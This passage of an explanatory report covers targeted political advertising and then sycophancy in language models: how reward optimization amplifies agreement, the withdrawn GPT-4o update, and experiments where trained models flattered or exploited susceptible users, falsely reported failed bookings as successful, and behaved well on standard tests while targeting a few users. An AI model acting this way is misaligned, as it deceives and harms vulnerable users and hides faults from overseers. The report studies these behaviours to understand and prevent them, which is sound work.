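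A slightly closer example comes from the 2004 US election, when the Bush campaign held an invitation-only rally for Christian conservatives during the Republican convention. According to *Strategic Extremism* (Glaeser, Ponzetto and Shapiro, 2005), a senator there called for a broad socially conservative program that differed notably from the convention's televised speeches. Television viewers could have got the wrong impression of the party's priorities even if every speech was sincere.

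Advert libraries, public databases of the adverts a platform has carried, make larger studies possible. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) used Meta's library to examine over 110,000 adverts that 968 candidates and 453 parties ran for the 2024 European elections. It examined who saw the adverts but did not check whether their messages conflicted. To look for contradictions, researchers would have to find pairs of adverts by the same campaign on the same issue, check whether both could be true, and establish that different people saw them.

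### The cost of reaching the wrong voter

Campaigns may avoid incompatible promises because they can't be sure who will see them. In *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (2013), Hersh and Schaffner found that voters rarely prefer a targeted appeal to a general one, and that people who receive an appeal meant for somebody else penalize the candidate enough to cancel the gains from targeting.

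Their 2011 paper, an earlier version of this work, describes one of the experiments. They described a fictional candidate for Congress named Williams to 2,500 Americans, calling him a Democrat to some and a Republican to others. Williams promised to work hard for the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to vote for him.

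Williams scored close to 50 when he appealed to the middle class and about 30 when he made most of the narrower appeals. Latinos and union members did not clearly prefer appeals to their own group. "The middle class" is a vague phrase that includes most of the audience. In one poll from the time, 86% of Americans placed themselves somewhere in it.

The exception was a Republican Williams who appealed to religious conservatives. Hersh and Schaffner estimate that this appeal raised his rating by about 23 points among born-again Christians and lowered it by about 30 among everyone else. On those estimates, it raises his average rating only if at least 57% of the people who see it are born-again Christians, compared with 32% in the survey. The appeal would therefore lose him support if he sent it to everyone, but gain support if he mailed it to a reasonably accurate list of born-again Christians.

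Campaigns' lists are often inaccurate, though. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Barack and Mitt, take note* reports Hersh's estimate that 25% of the people campaigns target as Latino don't identify that way. In the experiments, non-Latinos who saw the Latino appeal rated Williams about 25 points lower than those who saw the general one. If a quarter of recipients react like that, the rest have to like the Latino appeal more than 8 points better than the general one for it to help overall, but Latinos rated the two about the same.

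The penalty gives campaigns a reason to be cautious, but it doesn't specifically discourage falsehoods, since Williams lost support for a promise he might have meant. It also shrinks as the data improve. An assistant that builds its memory profile from what users have said about themselves should make fewer mistakes about their identity than a campaign using a purchased voter list.

### When mostly supporters are listening

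Glaeser, Ponzetto and Shapiro's model explains why speakers take extreme positions when a message reaches some voters more than others. In a simple election, a party wins the most votes by taking the position of the voter in the middle. The model adds that supporters may stay at home if the party doesn't excite them, and that they are more likely than opponents to hear what it says.

In the model, people are keener to vote for a party the closer its position is to what they want, and keener to vote against it the further away it is. This dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance. It follows that the best position for a party is the average of what everyone wants, with each person weighted by their chance of hearing the message. For two groups of equal size, that gives

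best position = (h_s × x_s + h_o × x_o) / (h_s + h_o)

where x_s and x_o are the positions that supporters and opponents want, and h_s and h_o are the shares of each group that hear the message. Suppose supporters want a position of +6 and opponents want −6, and a speech always reaches 90% of supporters.

| Share of opponents who hear the speech | Best position for the party |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
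| 60% | +1.2 |
| 30% | +3 |
| 0% | +6 |

A party stays in the center when its message reaches all voters equally, but says exactly what its average supporter wants when only its supporters can hear it.

Voters in the model who miss the party's speech still guess its position correctly, so extremism wins the party no extra votes in the end. The party would do better without a private audience. But once its opponents expect an extreme position, it can't gain by quietly becoming moderate, because they wouldn't notice and its supporters would be disappointed.

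Each party in the model has a single position and never says anything false, so the model explains extreme messages better than contradictory or dishonest ones. Some of the evidence for it does concern honesty. Glaeser and colleagues found that the two main American parties used similar, moderate language about taxes, although tax rates differed considerably between them. The parties moved far apart in what they said about abortion, but abortion rates did not depend on which party was in power. This suggests that their words about abortion were a poor guide to what they would do, but it is weak evidence of insincerity because a party may fail to change abortion rates for other reasons, such as court decisions.

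The model also predicts that religion will divide parties most when slightly less than half the population goes to church, because a smaller group isn't worth courting and a larger one contains too many of the other side's supporters. In California, where 38% of voters attended church at least monthly, churchgoers were about 11% more likely to vote Republican, according to The New York Times' *Why are Americans so divided over religious issues* (2004). In South Carolina, where 62% did, they were only 4% more likely. The researchers found the same pattern across countries, but religious and less religious places differ in many other ways.

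Leaks weaken politicians' incentive to make extreme statements because they raise the share of opponents who hear the message. Glaeser told the newspaper that politicians would stop making extreme remarks in private if each one appeared within minutes on the Drudge Report, a widely read news site.

### Making private messages visible

An advert library lets opponents and journalists search for messages that a campaign meant for somebody else, so it deliberately exposes what a leak might expose by accident. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) says that the company introduced its transparency tools for political adverts in 2018 and that advertisers also have to prove who they are.

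Another approach is to restrict targeting. *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (2025) reports that in 2019 Google limited the targeting of election adverts to age, gender and general location, and Twitter stopped selling political adverts. Germany and the United Kingdom already banned paid political adverts on television and radio, but the British ban does not apply online.

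The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), which came fully into force on 10 October 2025, combines both approaches. According to the European Commission, each political advert must carry a label showing who paid for it and, if it is targeted, which audience it is for. According to the legal website Mondaq, personal data can be used for targeting only if the data controller collected it from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. The regulation also bans profiling based on sensitive information, such as political opinions. It does not regulate the content of adverts, so it can discourage false or conflicting messages only if somebody notices them and objects.

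Meta stopped carrying political adverts in the EU on 6 October 2025, calling the EU's new requirements unworkable, and Google has also stopped carrying them. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reported that a pilot version of the EU's public library of political adverts opened for voluntary use on 12 October 2026, but that publishers will not have to use it until its official launch, for which the Commission had set no date. In November, the Commission also asked for evidence to help it write guidelines for the advert libraries that a separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to keep, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026).

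Some political adverts still appear despite platforms' rules against them. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found them in Ireland. Meta said it rejects such adverts when it becomes aware of them. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes systematic failures by platforms to enforce their rules on political adverts during Hungary's April 2026 election.

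Who Targets Me, which campaigns for transparency in political advertising, argues that the regulation has backfired. German parties and other political groups spent about €14 million on online adverts in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75% of political spending on the major platforms, while the Greens spent about ten times as much. In *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026), the group concludes that the end of online adverts hurt mainstream parties most and left campaigns relying more on feeds that reward emotional posts. In *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern*, Dachwitz (2026) agrees that feeds now matter more and reward populism, but thinks campaigns in eastern Germany have become more varied.

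The spending figures show which parties lost a tool they had used, but not whether the loss changed any votes. Neither account measures whether political messages became more truthful or consistent. Testing whether the transparency rules had that effect would require a market in which campaigns still buy targeted adverts and have to label them, and much of that market disappeared when Meta and Google left.

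Advert libraries also depend on each advert having fixed content that anyone can look up later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that campaigns now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Each conversation is different, so an opponent looking for contradictions would need access to thousands of private exchanges.

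## Why training on average ratings still teaches agreement with each user

Pooling ratings from thousands of people doesn't necessarily cancel out their biases, because a model can infer a user's opinion from the wording of the question and agree with it.

Suppose half of users ask the first question below about the cycle lane, and half ask the second. The true answer is that trade hardly changed, and each percentage is the share of raters who prefer a false answer to the true one.

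| Question | Prefer "the lane raised trade" to the truth | Prefer "the lane ruined trade" to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| "Hasn't the new lane been great for the shops?" | 60% | 20% |
| "Hasn't the new lane been terrible for the shops?" | 20% | 60% |
| Both questions together | 40% | 40% |

Across both questions, raters prefer the truth to either falsehood by 60% to 40%, so the true answer is the best single answer to give everyone. But if an assistant reads the question and tells each user what they already think, raters prefer its answer to the truth in 60% of comparisons.

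A model can learn a general rule of agreeing with whoever is asking, and apply it to vaccines, business plans and family quarrels. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that this rule doesn't favor either side of a debate, so ratings that cover both sides can still teach it.

One way to look for the rule is to let both parties to a conflict ask who was at fault. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, did this with 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini told both parties that they were not at fault in 24.6% of the conflicts. Instructions to put accuracy first lowered this to 19.4%, and instructions to put agreement first raised it to 62.7%. On an earlier benchmark, models sided with both parties in 48% of conflicts, according to *When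 the market asks no price*. Some of these double verdicts may be fair, since some conflicts are nobody's fault. But Naveed and Fain used the same conflicts in all three conditions, so fair verdicts can't explain why the rate was more than three times as high with agreement first as with accuracy first.

### How optimization strengthens a mild preference

Shapira and colleagues analyze what happens when developers optimize a model for ratings like these. The model starts out agreeing with a user's false belief some of the time. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to its reward:

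new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", because the right-hand side still has to be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. β is the strength of optimization. A larger β moves the model further from its starting point, toward responses with higher reward.

Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement with a false belief rises exactly when the average of e^(β × reward) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. When β is small, this means that agreeing answers earn more reward on average.

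Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 60% of the time. The standard formula for reward models turns this into a reward gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405. To keep things simple, let all agreeing answers earn the same reward as each other, and all correcting answers too. If the strength of optimization is 2, each agreeing answer gains a weight of e^(2 × 0.405) = 2.25 relative to a correction. A model that agreed 30% of the time before training now agrees

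0.3 × 2.25 / (0.3 × 2.25 + 0.7) ≈ 49% of the time.

The result is the same whichever side the user takes, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the user believes. At a strength of 5, agreement reaches about 76%, although raters still choose the correction 40% of the time.

The effect also depends on how often the model agreed before training. A model that agreed with a false belief only 1% of the time would do so about 2% of the time after training at a strength of 2. Training therefore adds little agreement where a model has the facts right and consistently states them, and much more where it sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects.

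Training can still increase agreement overall when raters severely mark down harmful agreement. For example, a model might have ten equally likely agreeing answers. Nine are pleasant flattery that raters prefer to the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth gives dangerous advice that they prefer only 1% of the time. The tenth answer pulls the average reward for agreeing slightly below the reward for correcting, so very weak optimization would make agreement slightly rarer. At an optimization strength of 2, however, training almost eliminates the dangerous answer and makes the other nine more common, so total agreement rises from 30% to about 46%.

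### Which way real reward models lean

The theory covers what follows if reward models favor agreement, but not how often they do. To measure this, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added signs that the user held a wrong belief. The user either tentatively suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models.

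On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers earned a higher average reward. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged the model. The researchers had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased agreement on questions where agreeing answers earned more reward, and reduced it where corrections earned more.

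The reward favored the correction on most questions, so optimization doesn't always increase sycophancy. Whether a model becomes more sycophantic overall depends on how common each kind of question is and how large the reward gaps are. In this experiment, the model did agree with users' mistakes more often after full reinforcement learning than before it.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran a stricter test on five reward models. They kept only questions on which a reward model ranked the right answer first when the user expressed no opinion, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of these cases.

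Three of the five reward models came from the same training process but started from different language models, and their rates ranged from 24% to 43%. The ratings a company collects therefore don't fully determine how strongly its reward model favors agreement.

### Subtracting the advantage

A developer could subtract any unfair advantage that agreement receives. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty that applies whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, and they calculate the smallest one that prevents agreement from rising during training. In the example with the 60% preference, the penalty is 0.405, which cancels the advantage exactly. The model then agrees 30% of the time, as it did before training. Reducing agreement further would require a larger penalty.

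Shapira and colleagues derived this penalty but didn't test it. They cite work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when choosing the best of several answers.

The penalty is hard to apply to the right answers, because a developer needs a program that recognizes agreement and some way of knowing that the user's belief is false. Agreement can be hard to recognize. The café answer from the first section praises the menu and leaves out the rent but never says that the plan is sound, so a detector that looks for explicit endorsement would miss it. Training could then push the model towards this kind of answer, because it would please raters without triggering the penalty.

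Fein and colleagues tried a simpler method that doesn't require knowing whether the user is right. They looked for a single pattern in a reward model's internal activity that corresponds to agreement and removed it. The technique had worked well on other faults, such as marking down answers that express uncertainty. With agreement, they couldn't reduce support for users' wrong suggestions without also reducing support for correct ones or causing other problems. This makes sense if agreement is often a sign of a good answer. Users are right about many things, and a reward model that didn't take this into account would rate answers less accurately.

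### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of its withdrawn GPT-4o update describes how ratings can produce this problem in a product with very many users. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. The feedback included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI had added to its reward signals. These clicks came from the people who had asked the questions, but OpenAI was optimizing for their pooled approval rather than any one user's.

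OpenAI had good reason to use the clicks, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A change in weights can have this effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.3 above an agreeing answer, while users' clicks score the agreeing answer 0.4 above the correction. If clicks carry a fifth of the weight, the correction wins by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16. If they carry half, the agreeing answer wins by 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.05, so training now favors agreement even though nobody's preferences have changed.

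Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual tests of skill and behavior, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test that tracked clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but their main concern was its tone and style. The launch process included no test for sycophancy, and internal testing didn't explicitly flag it. OpenAI gave the favorable results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

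The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

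The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because, much like the new training signal, it measured whether users liked the answers they received. If users enjoy flattery, a more flattering model will do well on both. The experts' impressions, which didn't depend on users' approval, were the only part of the review that hinted at a problem. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, invite some users to try new models before release, and block launches over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good.

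The episode is weaker evidence about any single cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Its account can't show how much the clicks contributed, and OpenAI linked memory to worse sycophancy only in some cases.

### Does it matter whether the rater asked the question?

The clicks on GPT-4o's answers came from the users who had received them, and independent raters might have judged the same answers differently. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might prefer an answer that agrees with the user. The rater may think it treats the user more kindly, even without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and like to see it confirmed.

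The second reason should be strongest when the rater wrote the question, because the question then contains the rater's own belief. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that self-rated feedback produces more sycophantic reward models than independent ratings do, but they didn't test this.

To see how large the difference could be, suppose people choose the answer that matches their own belief 80% of the time, whoever asked the question. Users who rate their own answers will then prefer agreement 80% of the time. If strangers rate the answers instead, and half of them share the user's belief, agreement wins

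0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50% of the time

and earns no extra reward. The strangers act as a mixed audience for an answer that only one person will receive. If 90% of them share the user's mistake, however, agreement wins 74% of the time, and independent ratings help very little. They also help little if raters mainly want the answer to be kind, since a stranger can want that as much as the user does.

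Existing rating datasets give some indirect evidence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three public datasets. The gap they report is how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The last column covers claims about morality or relationships that the grader judged invalid.

| Dataset | Raters | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) | Gap on invalid moral claims |
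|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of a user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps look small partly because ties were common. Among pairs that weren't tied, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, close to the 60% in the worked example. In Community Alignment, it was about 52%.

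Most of this agreement was harmless, though. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only agreement that the user's claim didn't deserve, the gaps shrank to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They conclude that the data don't support the simple story that people generally reward flattery. But they also warn that if users are usually right, raters who care only about accuracy will usually choose answers that agree with them, and a model may learn from this to agree even with users who are wrong.

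These figures depend on the AI grader. It matched the majority verdict of human reviewers on 92% of 299 examples, but different AI graders often disagreed about which of two answers was more agreeable. Still, all three graders the researchers tried found a positive overall gap in every dataset.

### What the datasets can't settle

The last column of the table appears to support the conjecture about self-rated feedback. Chatbot Arena's raters are real users choosing answers for themselves, and they showed by far the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. The overall gap in Chatbot Arena also grew from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high, while the gap in HH-RLHF fell from 12.5 to 2.9. This may be because people want reassurance most when the problem is their own.

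Testing the conjecture properly would require knowing who wrote each question, and the three datasets can't be clearly sorted into self-rated and independent. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were playing the part of a user, so they may not have held the beliefs in the conversations they judged, even if they wrote the user's messages themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe who chose the answers in Community Alignment but not who wrote the questions. If the annotators wrote their own questions, the dataset with the smallest gap is also self-rated, which would count against the conjecture.

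The datasets differ in other ways too. Raters in Community Alignment chose from four answers rather than two, and the project was designed to capture diverse values, which may have made them judge more carefully. Its conversations also covered more moral and personal subjects than those in the other two datasets. Language doesn't seem to explain the small gap, since the gap was only 0.7 points among the English conversations.

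Community Alignment's raters also didn't dislike agreement consistently. Those in the United States preferred the more agreeable answer by 10.1 points when responding to invalid factual claims, but the less agreeable answer by 14.2 points when responding to contested claims about the user's own character or feelings. Both figures come from a few hundred comparisons at most, but they suggest that a small average gap can hide strong preferences in opposite directions, and a reward model can learn each separately.

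The conjecture is plausible but unproven without a direct test. Such a test would have the people who asked the questions and strangers rate the same answers, then train a reward model on each set of ratings.

Shapira and colleagues see their results as a reason to rely less on human ratings and more on explicit rules or supervision by other models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that explicit rules can also encourage sycophancy. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage it, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had an AI model turn each into grading rules. The request never mentioned sycophancy, but the rules for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

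They then used an AI judge with these rules to train a small language model. When the rules favored a value, the model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, averaged over the 20 values. The rate was 36.9% when the rules favored the opposite of each value and 37.9% under neutral rules. The effect is small, and values chosen at random sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it. Unlike a user, an AI judge has no opinion of its own for the model to confirm, but it can still reward agreement if its instructions equate kindness with agreement.

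### How users judge agreeable answers

The rating datasets record people's choices between existing answers. Researchers can go further with experiments that control how much an assistant agrees with people, then ask those people what they thought of it.

In the most prominent of these studies, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first compared 11 AI models with people who had given advice on the same problems. The models approved of users' actions 49% more often than the people did. In 2,000 cases where a Reddit community had judged the person to be in the wrong, the models sided with that person 51% of the time on average.

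The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read one reply, which either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a model that either took their side or opposed them. Those who got agreement rated themselves 62% and 43% more in the right in the two imagined conflicts, and 25% more in the real ones. They were also 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to apologize or make amends, respectively.

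Participants still preferred the agreeing replies. A preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives figures for one of the experiments with imagined conflicts and for the one with real conflicts. In both, participants rated the agreeing replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the model again. They also trusted the model 6–9% more.

These results are relevant to the conjecture about self-rated feedback, although Cheng and colleagues didn't design the experiments to test it. People who only imagined being the user preferred agreement about as much as people discussing their own lives. If imagining is enough to produce this preference, paid raters who put themselves in the user's place may reward flattery nearly as much as users do. The comparison is rough because one group read a single reply and the other had an eight-round conversation.

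The experiment with real conflicts is also limited as evidence about truthfulness, because the researchers instructed one model to treat the participant's behavior as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified, whatever had happened. Some participants who disliked the critical model may have been right to. The imagined conflicts give a better comparison because a community had judged the person to be in the wrong, though a community's judgment of a quarrel is less certain than a fact.

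Users don't seem able to correct for flattery themselves. In the preprint, participants described the agreeing model as objective or fair about as often as the disagreeing one. Yet the study's senior author, Dan Jurafsky, told Stanford University (2026) that users are aware that models flatter people. Users can know this in general and still take a particular compliment at face value.

### Does more flattery win more approval?

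Naveed and Fain's results suggest that approval levels off well before a model agrees with everything. If more agreement always earned higher ratings, optimization would push a model that far. They instructed one version of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy first, one to be gently agreeable, and one to agree almost regardless of the facts, and gave a fourth no special instructions. The instructions hardly affected the model's general knowledge but strongly affected how it responded to pressure. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still gave the right answer at the end 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most agreeable one.

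Then 200 people each discussed three political topics, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the four versions and rated it on five-point scales. The accurate version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the ordinary version averaged 4.41 and 4.26. The accurate version scored 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most agreeable one.

Neither of the two agreeable versions scored significantly higher than the ordinary model on any of these measures. The ordinary model already agreed with users often, so extra agreement brought no detectable benefit. Naveed and Fain's study is too small to rule out a modest benefit. Still, it suggests that developers who train on approval get lower ratings by making an ordinary model more independent, but may gain little by making it more agreeable.

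The participants may have objected to the accurate version's tone rather than its accuracy. It was more willing to disagree, but it may also have sounded colder, and the study can't separate the two. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so no participant chose between a correct answer and a wrong one.

### Readers with nothing at stake

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* separates tone from agreement by keeping the verdict the same. Its 200 participants read about conflicts in which someone else had asked whether he or she was in the wrong. They then compared two replies that both told the asker "yes", the original and a version rewritten to acknowledge the asker's point of view.

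These readers had nothing at stake but still preferred the more understanding reply. On a seven-point scale, they rated the rewritten human comments 1.50 points higher than the originals. Readers who thought the asker was in the wrong rated them 1.66 points higher, so sympathy for the asker's side doesn't explain the preference. The rewritten AI replies gained only 0.13 points, probably because the originals were already much gentler than the human comments.

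Independent raters will therefore reward a considerate tone too, which is not untruthful in itself, but training may change the verdict along with the tone. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash to be more receptive, the models became kinder but also shifted their verdicts towards the user. When the models instead wrote their answer first and then revised only its tone, the verdicts hardly moved. A developer who wants both accuracy and a considerate tone could follow the same order in training and score the two separately. Users' approval would be a reasonable guide to the tone score, but the accuracy score would need another source.

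## How a model can learn to single out susceptible users

Users differ in how they react to flattery as well as in what they believe. One person with a weak plan for a café will thank an assistant for encouraging them, while another will give it a thumbs-down for ignoring the rent. A model that can tell these two people apart can flatter the first, be honest with the second, and win approval from both, whereas a model that can't has to treat them alike.

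Suppose training aims for the highest average approval, and a harmful, flattering answer gains one point from a susceptible user and loses one point from anyone else, compared with an honest answer. If the model has no clues about who is asking, flattery pays only if more than half of all users are susceptible. Clues change the calculation. Let s be the share of users who are susceptible, d the share of them that the model correctly picks out and flatters, and f the share of everyone else that it flatters by mistake. Flattery then pays when

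s × d > (1 − s) × f

If 2% of users are susceptible and the model picks out 90% of them, the left side is 0.018, so f has to stay below 0.018 / 0.98, or about 1.8%. Among 10,000 users, the model would gain 180 points from susceptible people and would still gain overall if it mistakenly flattered fewer than 180 of the other 9,800. If each mistake lost five points instead of one, f would have to stay below about 0.4%. A model that never flattered the wrong users would gain from flattery however few susceptible users there were.

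### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In the founding experiment on this problem, Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose safety training usually kept it from giving harmful advice. They trained it on the reactions of simulated users in four settings.

- In the therapy setting, users describe a problem such as gambling and want encouragement to carry on.
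- In the booking setting, users ask for a ticket, but the booking tool fails and they can't see the error.
- In the advice setting, users wonder whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- In the politics setting, users ask questions that hint at their own views.

In each round of training, the model held 160 conversations with another language model, which played the users and rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the ten highest-rated conversations as thumbs-up and the ten lowest-rated as thumbs-down. They adjusted the model to make answers like those in the thumbs-up group more likely and answers like those in the thumbs-down group less likely, then started the next round with the updated model.

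At first, all the simulated users gave feedback that could reward harmful answers. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging addictions, agreeing with extreme political opinions and telling customers that failed bookings had gone through.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Before each conversation, the model read a short profile of the user. The profiles of susceptible users suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

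A profile that describes someone as gullible is an unusually clear clue, so Williams and colleagues also tried other clues. Half the users in these versions of the experiment were susceptible.

| What the model could see | What happened |
|---|---|
| No profile, but a message that made the user's susceptibility fairly obvious | The model learned the harmful behavior faster than with the original profiles |
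| No profile, and a message with only faint clues | It struggled to tell users apart after one message but managed easily after two |
| Identical opening messages from both kinds of user | It had to find out by talking, and behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with others |
| Profiles in which only the user's favorite color gave a clue | It learned the harmful behavior faster than with the original profiles |

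The third version shows how much the 2% result may depend on clear clues. If gains and losses are one point each, as in the earlier example, a model with those error rates would gain from flattery only if more than 21% of users were susceptible, though it could do better by flattering users more selectively.

The favorite-color version shows that a model can learn to target susceptible users without any information about their vulnerability. Any detail that predicts a user's reaction is enough, so deleting sensitive facts from a profile may not prevent targeting. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing users as gullible may even have slowed the learning, because the description could make a safety-trained model more careful with them.

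### Why ordinary tests missed it

The researchers ran existing tests for sycophancy and toxic language on the trained models. Models trained only on susceptible users often scored about the same as before training. Models trained on users of whom just 2% were susceptible scored no differently from the original model.

These tests use generic questions, which don't contain the clues that trigger the harmful behavior. Testing the model on a random sample of users would help only a little. If it misbehaves with every susceptible user and nobody else, 98% of its answers will look fine. A better test would use pairs of users who have the same problem but differ in how easily they are influenced, and compare the answers each receives. The tester would have to know which differences to try, and few people would think to include favorite color.

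Safeguards helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting but improved scores on the standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of their trips instead.

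Reading the model's reasoning wasn't a reliable safeguard either. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

### Are anonymous raters safer?

A company could rely on paid raters instead of its users' clicks. Williams and colleagues argue that paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because the model generally knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on raters on average, but it can't tell a particular falsehood only to the few raters who would like it. In the earlier example, the model would again have no clues, so flattery would have to please more than half of the raters.

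The main exception they give is when raters hold the conversations themselves, as in HH-RLHF, one of the rating datasets from the previous section. A rater's messages then give the model clues about how that rater will react.

Keeping raters anonymous may also protect users less than it protects the raters. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that raters may want to see a user reassured even when the problem isn't the raters' own. The model can then learn to reassure anyone who pleads for it, without knowing anything about the raters.

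### Do larger models behave better?

Williams and colleagues' experiment shows that targeting can emerge, but not how often it would in practice. The users were language models, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful answers. The booking tool failed every time, and users in the advice setting who acted harmfully had a good experience. Only the therapy setting included a small minority of susceptible users. Models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behavior, but even the largest of these is small by current standards.

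In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 older open models that had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were susceptible. The researchers measured how much more harmful each model's answers were to susceptible users than to others.

Larger models had smaller gaps in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and gap) but larger gaps in the advice and politics settings (+0.81 and +0.72).

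The contrast between therapy and advice is surprising, because both involve a user considering something harmful. But in the therapy setting, the model was told that it was a therapist and that some users were easily influenced. In the advice setting, it was a general chatbot and had to judge from a user's writing how much they wanted approval. In one example, an aspiring fashion model asked whether to start smoking to stay thin, and the trained chatbot praised the idea and urged the user to go ahead. When a stressed new parent asked for healthier ways to cope, it offered suggestions such as relaxation techniques.

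Eshuijs and colleagues then changed the advice setting step by step to resemble the therapy one. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between larger size and more exploitation. The results came close to those for therapy only when they also stated the users' vulnerability and removed the differences in writing style. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit warnings but are also better at detecting and exploiting an approval-seeking tone. Since real users seldom say that they are easily influenced, the second ability may matter more in practice.

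Safety training also made a difference. In the therapy setting, two 7-billion-parameter models without it exploited susceptible users about as much as the smallest safety-trained models did. But the protection was hard to assess in advance. Three models from the same family began training with no gap between how they treated susceptible users and others, yet one of them ended up with a larger gap than the two smallest models in the family.

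Existing safety tests were mostly poor predictors of which models would learn to exploit users. One exception was a sycophancy test. Models that scored well on it before training exploited users less in the advice setting, but the scores had no statistically reliable relationship with exploitation in the other two settings. The simulated ratings are a weak point of this study, because a second language model's judgments often differed from them.

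### Newer models with a sales target

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 more recent models on a related question. Without training them on feedback, the researchers gave the models a hidden business goal and checked whether they used customers' weaknesses to pursue it.

In one case, an airline customer who was very short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight budget as a reason. The researchers paired each message with one in which the customer said the opposite, such as that money was no problem, to distinguish targeting from ordinary salesmanship.

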